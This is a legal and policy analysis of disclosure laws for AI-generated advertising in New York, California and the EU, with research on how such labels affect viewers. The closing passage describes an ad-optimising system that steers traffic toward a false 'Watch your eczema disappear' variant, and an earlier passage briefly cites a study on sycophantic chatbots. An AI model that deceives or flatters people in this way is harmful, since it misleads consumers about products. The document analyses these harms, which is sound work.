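The test of false appearance is separate from the UCPD's test for misleading advertising. The Commission treats content as inauthentic if it is not what it purports to be, including in whether real people took part, even if nobody intended to mislead. An ad can therefore give a false appearance without misleading anyone about the product. Unlike in New York, context matters in Europe. If the audience does not expect authenticity, as with special effects in a film, the content is not a deep fake. Advertisers would have difficulty arguing that nobody expects the family in a soup commercial to be a real family, because the guidelines count fully AI-generated actors among the elements likely to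 give a false appearance even in films.

The Commission's approach to product images is closer to ordinary advertising law. It treats a generated image as a deep fake if the image makes a product look better than it does in real life. A photograph of a real car on a generated road does not count as a deep fake if the ad is unlikely to mislead people about the car.

Deep fakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure that does not spoil the work. Some ads may qualify, but purely commercial content that is recognisable as such does not.

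Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market, giving their providers until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that deployers of deep fakes got no extension. Content in circulation before 2 August needs no retroactive label, although the Commission recommends one where technically feasible, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

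Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* adds that a missing label may also be a misleading omission under consumer law. Article 7(5) of the UCPD treats information that EU law requires in advertising as material, which could partly settle whether European consumers need to know about AI in ads. A claimant would still have to show that the omission was likely to change what the average consumer did.

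China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put visible labels on generated content that could confuse the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata. People who post such content, including ads, must declare it. The labelling duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, apply to AI companies but not to advertisers who only use their tools. In December 2025, after a surge of ads in which invented experts promoted food and medicines, the Korean government announced plans to close this gap by requiring people who post AI-generated ads to label them.

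### Five difficult ads

The definitions lead to different results for borderline ads. No court has yet ruled on any of them, so the table gives the most likely result for each.

| Ad | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated hand wears a real watch | Unclear | Label | Probably no label if the watch looks as it does in life |
| A cartoon character praises a cereal | No label | No label | No label |
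| A generated voice reads a radio ad | Exempt | Label | Probably a label |
| AI alters a photograph of a human model | Label only if nobody can recognise her | Label only if nobody can recognise her | Depends on what the change leads viewers to believe |
| A generated presenter appears in an ad made for one viewer | Label if the advertiser knows | Label | Label |

New York's definition requires the impression of a "human performer", and a generated hand may or may not give that impression. California's text fairly clearly covers a generated hand that is in the foreground and illustrates the product. TechNet's coalition asked for an exemption that would have covered a generated hand "faithfully modeling the advertised product", but the legislature left it out. The Commission's guidelines do not mention hands, but they treat new backgrounds and arrangements of existing products as minor changes,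 and a generated wrist under a real watch seems similar.

Viewers do not mistake a cartoon for a human performance. The Commission gives the example of a cheese ad in which generated mice argue about cheese. Stylised humans are harder to classify. New York's definition does not mention realism, so a slightly stylised digital woman may need a label there if her makers intended her to pass for a human performer.

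In April 2026 the California bill's author agreed to exempt audio-only ads, but by June amendments had brought them back under the bill. TechNet's coalition objected that a spoken label uses up scarce airtime and that the concern about synthetic performers is "at its weakest" in audio. The airtime objection is fair, because the required sentence takes about three seconds of a fifteen-second ad. The second objection is doubtful, because a radio listener has only the voice to go on and cannot check for visual errors such as a malformed hand.

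An advertiser who uses AI to slim a recognisable model's waist needs no label in New York or California. If the software changes her face until nobody could identify her, she counts as a synthetic performer. Yet the slimmer waist is more likely to mislead someone buying a dress. The definitions also do not settle who must be able to recognise her, which matters because most models are recognisable to their friends but not to the public. The Commission instead considers how far the change affects viewers' belief that the picture is authentic. It says cosmetic adjustments may be minor but treats de-ageing an actor as significant.

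None of the three laws sets a minimum audience, so they can apply to an ad shown to a single viewer. In New York, the difficulty is showing that the advertiser knew the ad used a generated presenter, because software may have added one for that viewer without telling the company. But a company that set up the campaign to use generated people would have trouble denying that it knew. In Europe, the guidelines tell deployers to consider the foreseeable audience, including older people and others who are easier to fool, instead of a hypothetical average person. If software chose the ad for a viewer because she is 80, the deployer has to consider whether an 80-year-old would take the presenter for real.

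### The Resemble AI audit

A study of Facebook and Instagram ads suggests that AI labels in the ad text are extremely rare. Resemble AI, a California company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, searched Meta's public Ad Library in September 2026 for the names of 509 companies. It scanned 37,768 image and video files with its own detector, which flagged 3,379, or 8.9%, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files appeared in ads whose text mentioned AI. Rijo reports that 70% of the fakes that Resemble classified looked like real photographs or footage and that 46% showed a person.

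The name search also returned files from resellers, affiliates, creators and scam pages, so the 8.9% does not describe the companies' own advertising. Resemble sorted the files by who had run them and based its figures for brands on 28,463 files from 389 companies. The study doesn't explain why the other 120 companies had no files from their own pages.

Resemble describes every rate as "a floor" because it did not scan the sound in the main collection. In a smaller set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, where it did, the audio alone revealed 62 of the 142 fakes. But the rates are minimums only if the detector rarely flags genuine files. If it wrongly flagged 2% of roughly 35,000 genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 would be mistakes. Resemble is also a poor judge of its own detector, because a high count of unlabelled fakes helps to sell it, and the study's last page advertises it.

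Even if every flag were correct, the study would not show that 3,377 files broke the law. The headline count covers only the text accompanying the ads, and a caption inside a video can satisfy New York's law. More than half of the flagged files showed no person, so they could not contain a synthetic performer. Resemble could not determine where most of the ads had run, because Meta removes American commercial ads from its public library once they stop running. Some may never have appeared in New York or the EU. The study does support the claim that advertisers almost never disclose AI use in the accompanying text, even when the ad shows a realistic face.

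Resemble also checked 971 files for provenance metadata, the hidden record of a file's origin, and found none. A regulator therefore cannot count on finding it in an ad that has already run. The tools that made the files may have added it, since editing or uploading a file can remove it.

### Free speech and compelled labels

American advertisers argue that the state laws force them to speak even when they have misled nobody. According to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026), the industry said that California's law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

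The First Amendment protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980), the government may ban misleading ads outright, but to restrict accurate ads for lawful products, it needs a substantial interest and a carefully designed rule. The Court is more lenient when the government requires advertisers to add information. In *Zauderer* (1985), it let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to disclose that they could still owe court costs. Because an advertiser has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own service, a disclosure requirement is valid if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

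California's legislators wrote the bill with *Zauderer* in mind. The bill describes the label as "a purely factual commercial disclosure", though a court will decide for itself whether it is. The wording is easy to defend, since "no human performer is depicted" is either true or false. The state's interest in making the advertiser say it needs more defence.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered that interest substantial because synthetic performers can have a flawless look that is impossible in real life, which can be inherently deceptive, and because shoppers may want to consider whether a company uses human actors. The first reason applies equally to retouched photographs of humans, which need no label. The second resembles an argument that the federal appeals court covering New York rejected in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996). The court blocked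 a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because consumer curiosity alone could not justify it.

In 2009 the same court upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, and it limited *Amestoy* to laws justified only by consumer curiosity. Defenders of section 396-b can therefore argue that *Amestoy* does not apply because the section prevents deception. The bill's justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, is that without notice people find it harder to tell "fact from fiction". A fixed rule may also prevent deception better than case-by-case enforcement, because an advertiser can follow it without guessing what viewers believe. The deception argument is stronger for ads with generated doctors or customers than for an ad with generated people strolling through a park.

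The industry preferred to require a label only if the synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material point. This would remove most of the constitutional risk, but also most of the law's effect, because an ad that deceives people about a material point is already illegal. A label often would not correct the deception. Opponents also worried that people learn to ignore labels they see everywhere. Whether that is true is an empirical question about how viewers react to labels.

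Opponents can also point to the union's role. SAG-AFTRA told legislators that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers "a clear choice" about replacing human performers, and the governor's announcement presents the law as protection for workers. A court could accept a purpose other than preventing deception, as the federal appeals court in Washington did in 2014 when it upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. But protecting jobs by making viewers uneasy about a lawful production method is a less familiar reason for a compelled label. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* offers the state a safer justification. It treats nondisclosure as another misleading omission under existing false-advertising law, and it recommends tailoring the duty carefully. California's limits on prominence and realism make its law easier to defend on that basis than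 New York's, which may reach digital extras and old-fashioned computer graphics.

### Whether federal policy overrides the state laws

Hours after Hochul signed New York's law, the White House issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directs the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and makes some federal broadband and discretionary funding conditional on states not keeping "onerous" ones. According to Croke Fairchild, lawyers disagree about whether the order covers laws that require labels on synthetic performers. The order also faces legal challenges.

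An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To defeat section 396-b in court, the Department of Justice would need a conflicting federal law or a constitutional objection, such as the one about compelled speech. The FTC's proposed policy on steering AI systems offers a possible conflict, because the agency contends that Section 5 overrides state laws that force AI companies to distort accurate answers. That theory applies poorly to a label, which truthfully states that a performer is synthetic and changes nothing else in the ad, so an advertiser can obey both the state and the FTC. The FTC already asks advertisers to disclose when actors are playing customers.

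The practical case for a single federal rule is stronger. Jablon and Malouf warn that a company cannot assume that complying in one state satisfies another, and they expect more states to pass different laws. For now the conflict is manageable, since a prominent notice in California's wording would probably satisfy New York too. Complying with ten or twenty statutes would be much harder, particularly if each required its own wording. Congress could replace them all with one standard. Until it does, the federal government's most effective leverage may be funding, because a state could leave its label law unenforced to protect its broadband grant, even if the law would have survived in court.

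## What an AI label does to the people who see it

Legislators in New York, California and Brussels expect AI labels to protect the people who see them, but a label can do that only under several conditions. Viewers must be unable to tell without the label that an ad is AI-generated, and they must notice the label and understand it. It must then correct a false belief they hold, and the correction must change what they do. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately, and labels do much better on some than on others.

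### Telling generated people from real ones

Most people are poor at telling AI-generated images from real photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort difficult pictures into real photographs and images made with Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved little with practice. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which reviews nine studies of generated faces, likewise finds that untrained viewers often do no better than chance on high-quality fakes. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) summarises some earlier experiments in which viewers rated generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. A few people have an exceptional memory for faces, and Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated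 faces*, found that 283 of them were better at spotting fakes than 381 ordinary participants.

People also have trouble telling AI voices from real ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard 16 excerpts from scam calls, and their average accuracy was below chance. They relied on pauses, hesitation and emotion, which speech software can now imitate, and often mistook recordings of real people for AI.

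How well viewers recognise AI-generated video depends on how the software made it. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real. Participants recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still picture but only 43% of those generated from a written description. They also judged 36% of the real clips to be AI-generated. The clips showed historical scenes, film material and nature, so the figures may not carry over exactly to an ad in which a woman talks about face cream. But the participants knew that some clips were fake and were looking for them, unlike people scrolling past an ad. It is safe to assume that far more than a significant minority of viewers would take a good synthetic performer for a real person.

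### Noticing the label

The most direct evidence on noticing comes from MediaScience, an advertising research company that tested four kinds of label on video ads with 900 Americans. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports how many viewers in each group identified the ad as AI-generated:

| Label | Viewers who identified the ad as AI-generated |
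|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Icon | 38% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 40% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 46% |
| Text throughout | 49% |

Half the viewers did not identify the ad as AI-generated even when the label stayed on screen throughout. Compared with no label, the best label informed about one additional viewer in eight. Most readers in the native-advertising experiments also missed the disclosure. Some labels are even harder to find. According to Google's *AI Transparency in ads*, Google's notices appear on a settings page that opens after a click, so people who only watch the ad never see them.

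According to Marketing Dive, MediaScience concluded from its test that the labels did no harm to brand recognition, viewers' feelings about the ad or their attitude to the brand. One reason for caution is that the company ran the study with MediaPet, its own platform for AI video. A stronger reason is that a label few people notice will look harmless in a study like this one, whatever its effect on those who do notice it. If only 13 viewers in 100 learn something new from a label, and those 13 then like the ad 30% less, average liking falls by about 4%. With some 180 people in each group, assuming an even split, the test could easily have missed a drop more than twice that size.

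### Reading it correctly

An "AI-generated" label describes where a picture came from, but it can also make people doubt the claim that accompanies it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labelling the image made people less inclined to believe or share the post, even when its claim was true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar effect for text in a representative sample of British adults. These results suggest that a label on the image of the generated family eating soup could make viewers doubt true statements about the soup.

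An AI label can also make people trust the content more. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran an experiment with 152,634 shoppers on a car-selling site in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some shoppers saw a summary of the strengths and weaknesses in other buyers' reviews, with or without the words "AI-Generated". The label raised the rate of requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.97%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38, in groups of about 22,000 people each. The researchers think shoppers credited AI with having processed a great many reviews, so the strengths seemed worth a visit to the dealer and the weaknesses seemed too well established to risk $62,000 on. Purchases were rare in every group, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 against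 85).

The wording of a label also affects trust. In a small Swedish interview study described in MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, people aged 18 to 30 trusted video ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they found cheap and lazy. Advertisers who can choose the wording will therefore prefer the gentler phrase, even for an ad in which every person is synthetic. California's prescribed sentence, "no human performer is depicted", leaves them much less room to soften the disclosure.

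A vague warning can be worse than none. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants were told that at least one of five videos was fake and asked to identify the fakes. Only 21.6% picked the one deepfake and no other video, while nearly half picked more than one. A notice that an ad "may contain AI-generated content" invites the same general suspicion without identifying which content is AI-generated.

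### Correcting the belief that matters

A label can change what people think about the author of a message without reducing the message's effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each read a short text in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the texts, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

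Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The texts raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label did not significantly change that effect. The estimated difference between labelled and unlabelled texts was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about a fifth.

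Labels could matter more in advertising than they did for these texts. GPT-4o argued from evidence, which readers can weigh regardless of who supplies it, whereas a testimonial depends on the person giving it. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more when appeals sound human. Their label also presented the AI favorably by calling it an "expert". *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. But people's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it changed their views, which is what Gallegos and colleagues measured.

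Warning people that a video is fake also seems not to stop it from influencing them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which a total of 673 people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The video influenced even those who had first read an explicit warning that it was fake. The pattern also holds for chatbots that flatter their users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, a plain notice that the system was AI had no measurable effect on how people saw it. Blunter warnings lowered their trust in it but not its influence on them.

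A viewer of the face-cream video may therefore accept that the woman is AI-generated and still be persuaded that the cream clears skin. If that belief is false, the label does not correct the harmful part of the deception.

Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled ads. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed Instagram-style posts to Germans. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an image from the 50th percentile to roughly the 39th. But after seeing labelled images, people found unlabelled ones slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth as large. The same side effect appeared in the two experiments on political posts.

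That side effect is harmless if every generated image has a label, because all unlabelled images are then real. With partial compliance, it helps those who leave the label off. If a label lowers an image's perceived authenticity by five units and each unlabelled image gains one, generated images as a group seem more authentic than they would without labelling whenever fewer than one in six has a label. The gain for unlabelled images probably shrinks when labels are very rare, as they are in the Resemble AI audit, so the damage would be greatest at some intermediate level of compliance, which the new laws are likely to produce in their first years.

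### Clicks and purchases

Without a label, generated ads perform at least as well as human-made ones. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers on Taboola, a platform that places ads on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. Taboola had given advertisers a free tool for generating images in 2023. The study matched each generated image with human-made ones that the same advertiser had launched on the same day in the same campaign. On average, the generated and human-made ads drew clicks at about the same rate.

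The difference in clicks between generated and human-made images depended on how artificial they looked. Five online raters scored each image from 0 for "definitely human-made" to 1 for "definitely AI-generated". A generated image that scored 0 drew about a third more clicks than a human-made image with the same score. That advantage disappeared at a score of about 0.55, and at 1 the generated image drew about a fifth fewer clicks. Looking artificial may partly mean looking bad, since human-made images that raters mistook for AI also had a lower click rate (0.55% against 0.67%). Either way, advertisers gain by hiding that an image is AI-generated, and this has become easier since 2023. When Exner and colleagues regenerated 48 of the images with newer models, raters found them less artificial.

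Other field tests had similar results. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports that generated ads in an Instagram campaign had a click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's ads, although the system had searched for the best-performing images. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found no difference between ads made by pairs of people and ads made by a person working with an AI agent, over 4.9 million impressions on X.

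NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports that researchers at New York University and Emory University found that fully generated ads got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but that disclosing the use of AI cut the click rate by 31.5%. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the test ran on Google's display network, and the 31.5% drop is relative to unlabelled human-made ads. If both figures come from the same comparison, the label reduced clicks on the generated ads by about 42%.

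Several studies attribute the penalty to a perceived lack of effort. According to MediaCat, eight studies that Patil and Rice published in June 2026 found that people took the disclosure as a sign of a low-effort ad and a low-quality product, especially when the product was handmade. Click rates fell by 2.23 percentage points, which is more than the average click rate on Taboola (0.71%), so the setting must have been different. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that AI disclosures on TikTok reduced engagement because viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have put in less effort. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less for disclosing AI use, whether or not the disclosure was compulsory.

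The loss of trust from an AI label may not last. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. If nearly all ads become synthetic, people may stop trusting an ad less because it is synthetic.

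### Why an advertiser might not label

If labels cost clicks and nobody catches most of the ads without them, advertisers who comply pay for their honesty. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, work this out for people who post on a platform such as YouTube and share its revenue. Their assumptions are:

- Each creator makes one item and earns in proportion to its quality, after the platform takes a share $r$.
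- A human-made item has quality 1 and costs $c$. An AI-generated item has quality $v$ and costs $\delta c$, with $\delta$ below 1.
- Viewers value a labelled AI item at a fraction $f$ of its quality. This fraction differs between creators, evenly spread from 0 to 1.
- The platform detects concealed AI with probability $\beta$, which is more than one half. Viewers then discount the item by a further factor $k$, and the platform imposes a penalty $p$.

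A creator who uses AI earns

$$(1-r)\,f v - \delta c$$

by disclosing it, and on average

$$(1-r)\big[\beta(fkv - p) + (1-\beta)v\big] - \delta c$$

by concealing it. Disclosure pays better when

$$f > \frac{(1-\beta)v - \beta p}{v(1-\beta k)}.$$

Wu and colleagues use $\beta = 0.6$ and $k = 0.8$ in their illustrations. With those values, if AI matches human quality ($v = 1$) and there is no penalty, the creator gains from disclosure only if a labelled item keeps at least 77% of its value. If the label reduces clicks by 31.5%, the item keeps 68.5%, so the creator does better to conceal. A penalty of about 7% of the item's value would reverse that, but this result depends on the model's good detector. If the platform caught only one concealed item in twenty, the same formula would require a penalty of nearly six times the item's value.

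When AI quality is moderate, creators whose audiences mind AI most keep making things by hand, those whose audiences mind it somewhat use AI and hide it, and those whose audiences hardly mind use AI and disclose it. Labels then appear mainly where viewers care least about them. A disclosure rule always makes the platform more transparent, but it lowers creators' total profit. The platform gains from the rule only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. Once AI content is good enough, the platform does best with no penalty.

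These conclusions are deduced from assumptions, some of which fit advertising badly. Creators depend on engagement, while advertisers depend on sales, and the one field study above that tracked purchases from generated ads found no significant difference from human-made ones. Creators in the model get no lasting reward for honesty, such as a reputation that brings customers back. The model also omits deception that leads viewers to buy products that don't work. Unlike the platform, a state attorney general has no reason to set the penalty at zero to keep good content coming. Still, the basic incentive to conceal doesn't depend on these details. An advertiser who labels AI-generated ads loses customers to a rival who doesn't, and if labels make unlabelled ads look more authentic, the honest advertiser also helps that rival.

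### A right to know and protection from harm

The strongest argument for labels as protection is that people cannot tell when an ad is AI-generated. But learning that a message is artificial does little to undo its influence, which matters more. Labels also don't help buyers tell which ads to avoid, because honest and fraudulent generated ads carry the same label. It discourages clicks on an honest ad for soup about as much as on a fraudulent one for a supplement.

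A label has to do much less to serve a right to know. It only has to be noticed and understood, though a small icon doesn't achieve even that. Someone may prefer companies that hire actors, or dislike being addressed by people who don't exist, and she can act on that preference only if she knows an ad is synthetic. Her reason to know doesn't depend on having been cheated. People do seem to care about origin for its own sake. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the researchers presented them as AI-generated.

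MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third* reports that IAB, a trade body for digital advertising, cites the 31.5% drop in clickthroughs to argue for labels only where AI could mislead people, because labels elsewhere penalise advertisers without protecting anyone. The same figure weakens the industry's position in a deception case, where the FTC doesn't judge whether buyers' preferences are justified. An advertiser who says that labels drive away a third of its clicks will find it hard to argue that buyers don't care whether an ad is made with AI.

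People may avoid labelled ads because they misread the label as a warning about the product. Patil and Rice's findings partly support this explanation. An experiment could test it by giving viewers reliable information about the product's quality along with the label. If viewers still avoided the labelled ads, that would reflect a real preference about origin. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that origin is material is fairly good for clicks and weak for purchases.

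Labels are most likely to protect buyers when the false belief is about the speaker, as with the AI-generated doctors who sell supplements. A viewer who learns that the doctor does not exist loses her main reason to trust the advice. But Clark and Lewandowsky's results are discouraging even for these ads, because the confession in their study influenced viewers who knew it was fake. Regulators who want to protect people from useless supplements will do more good by challenging the health claim than by requiring a label.

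## Ads written for one person and the reasonable-consumer test

Before a regulator can challenge a health claim, it has to show that the ad makes one, and that can depend on who sees it. Suppose a face-cream ad says "Calm skin at last". Most people would take this as a phrase about moisturiser. Someone who searched for eczema treatments an hour earlier may take it to mean that the cream treats eczema. An advertiser with thousands of variants can show those words only to people with eczema and show everyone else something different.

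### Whose understanding counts in the United States

American law judges an ad by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, if a practice "affects or is directed primarily to a particular group", the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. This can help or hurt the advertiser. When the agency judges a prescription-drug ad aimed at doctors, it allows for their greater knowledge. When it judges an ad aimed at terminally ill people, it considers that they may be unusually open to exaggerated promises of a cure.

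In a 1975 case, a travel company sold seriously ill people trips abroad for "psychic surgery", an operation that did not exist. The FTC alleged that the company exploited the hopes of patients and their families and led some to forgo conventional treatment. Sellers can now find such buyers far more precisely. Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues describe "alternative" cancer clinics in Mexico and Arizona that matched their Google ads to the searches of cancer patients.

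The FTC's list of special audiences is open-ended, and whether a subgroup counts depends on the facts of the case, so people with eczema could qualify. Because the statement covers practices that merely *affect* a group, the advertiser need not have chosen the group. It should be enough that the software kept showing the ad to its members.

The choice of group can decide the case, because an ad is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If 4% of all adults but 40% of people with eczema would read "Calm skin at last" as a medical promise, the phrase is probably lawful on a billboard and deceptive in an ad that only people with eczema see. Outlandish interpretations don't count, even within the group.

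### The average and the vulnerable consumer in Europe

Article 5 of the UCPD uses the standard of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) explain in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* that authorities generally expect this consumer to be skeptical of advertising and to read the information supplied. Legal scholars have long complained that few real people behave this way.

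The directive allows two exceptions to that default. If a practice targets a group, the benchmark is the group's average member, so a commercial shown just before a children's programme has to be fair to the average child watching. If a practice affects a vulnerable group, the benchmark can be that group's average member even when the company targeted nobody in particular, provided the group is clearly identifiable and the company could have foreseen its vulnerability. The directive names infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, though Strycharz and Duivenvoorde note that it seems to cover other shared weaknesses.

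The EU's Court of Justice made the average-consumer default a little more realistic in November 2024, in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered customers insurance together with personal loans. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, but not that every risk of bias makes a practice unfair. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, add that the practice must be shown to have distorted behaviour in the particular situation. To win, an authority would therefore have to show how an ad affected people who sleep badly, not just that they make worse decisions.

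*Unfair commercial practices* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, lists mourning, divorce and unemployment among the circumstances that can make people vulnerable. An ad for training courses aimed at people who have just lost their jobs, for example, has to be fair to someone in that position. This applies even if the trader didn't foresee the vulnerability, as long as it reasonably could have.

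The EU may write the same idea into law. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would reword the vulnerability test to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the word "gravity" sets a high threshold, which would probably cover a recent bereavement but not a run of bad nights.

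Before publishing the proposal, the Commission asked whether to change the definition of the average consumer. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that this definition often fails to describe how people behave online. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade body for technology companies, objected that a new definition would be vague and upset settled law. *Redesigning the UCPD for the age of personalised marketing* argues that the present benchmarks cannot protect people from harmful personalisation and need replacing.

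### An audience of one

An ad can be unlawful even if only one person sees it. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Hungarian cable company had engaged in a misleading practice under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive by giving a single customer wrong information about his subscription. Choosing the benchmark consumer is harder. The Dutch consumer authority says that when a company personalises an ad for an individual, that individual can be the target group. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde doubt this, because the directive refers to a group.

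The Dutch approach also has the awkward consequence that, if the benchmark is the actual viewer, any misunderstanding of hers counts, even one that no advertiser could have predicted. A better approach is to define the group by the characteristics that led the software to choose the ad. Even if only one person saw a particular variant, a judge can still ask what "Calm skin at last" would mean to a reasonable 60-year-old with eczema who shops late at night.

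This works only if people can make sense of the characteristics. A ranking model may pick a variant using several hundred weak signals, and nobody may be able to say what kind of person those signals describe. Using the general public as the standard instead would favour the advertiser in the cases where the software had found someone unlike the general public. The campaign's results are a better substitute. If the ad drew three times as many clicks from people who had searched for eczema as from other viewers, that is some evidence that they saw a promise in it that others didn't.

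None of this matters if the ad states its false claim outright. "Clinically proven to cure eczema" means the same to everybody.

### How a copy test works

The usual way to find out what an ad implies is a copy test, a small randomised experiment. Suppose the FTC wants to know whether "Calm skin at last" conveys that the cream treats eczema. A research firm recruits 400 people who resemble the ad's audience, here people with eczema who buy face cream, and randomly assigns them to two groups of 200. One group sees the real ad, and the other sees a control ad that is identical except that neutral wording replaces the suspect phrase.

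Everyone then answers the same questions. Open questions come first, such as "What does this ad tell you about the cream?", because they don't suggest an answer. People usually mention only one or two points, so open questions tend to miss implied claims. Closed questions follow, such as "Does the ad suggest that the cream treats a skin condition, suggest that it doesn't, or say nothing about that?" These pick up more implied claims, but they encourage guessing.

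The control group, which sees the ad without the phrase, shows how much of the result comes from guessing or prior beliefs about creams. If 34% of people who saw the real ad say it promises to treat eczema, and 12% of the control group say the same, the phrase accounts for the 22-point difference. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way.

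The law sets no fixed percentage of consumers who must be misled before an ad counts as deceptive. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC against the tyre maker Firestone, saying it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the ad had misled 10% or 15% of buyers. In Lanham Act suits between competitors, 20% is usually enough after subtracting the control group's result, and 15% sometimes is. Most arguments about copy tests concern the sample and the control. A survey of the general public is weak evidence about an ad that only people with eczema saw, and a control ad that still implies a medical benefit will make the tested ad look less misleading than it is.

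### When regulators can do without one

Copy tests are slow and often cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the FTC prefers to determine the claim from the ad itself when it can. Kraft challenged that practice in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992). Its ads said that each slice of its processed cheese was made from five ounces of milk, and they emphasized children's need for calcium. The FTC concluded that the ads implied each slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, although processing removes about 30% of the calcium. Kraft argued that the agency needed a survey, but the appeals court disagreed because the implied claim was reasonably clear from the ads themselves.

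European courts usually work this way. The average consumer is a legal construct, and under British guidance enforcers need no evidence that the practice affected any actual consumer. A national court that finds an ad hard to interpret may order a survey but doesn't have to.

A trained official can read an ad in a minute, which makes this method attractive for a campaign with thousands of variants. It works badly when an ad's meaning depends on its targeting. An official will find nothing wrong with "Calm skin at last" unless she knows that the software showed it to people who had just searched for eczema.

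### Willis on deception that nobody intended

In *Deception by Design* (2020), law professor Lauren Willis argues that automated marketing will produce deceptive ads and make the deception very hard to prove. The problem has grown since, because language models can now produce convincing ads on demand.

She argues that if deception pays, a system that designs ads only to maximise profit will end up deceiving people, even if no human wanted it to. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, similarly observes that a complicated design process can produce manipulative apps by accident.

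Suppose a language model writes three ads for the face cream. Variant A says the cream moisturises for 24 hours. Variant B says it costs $18 and contains no perfume. Variant C says "Watch your eczema disappear", which is false. The software shows each to 10,000 people, and A gets 100 clicks, B gets 110 and C gets 160. It then allocates further traffic by the probability that each variant is the best, as Meta's system for ad copy does. The probability for C is about 99.9%. If the campaign runs to a million views, about 980,000 will be of the false ad, although the other two variants were honest.

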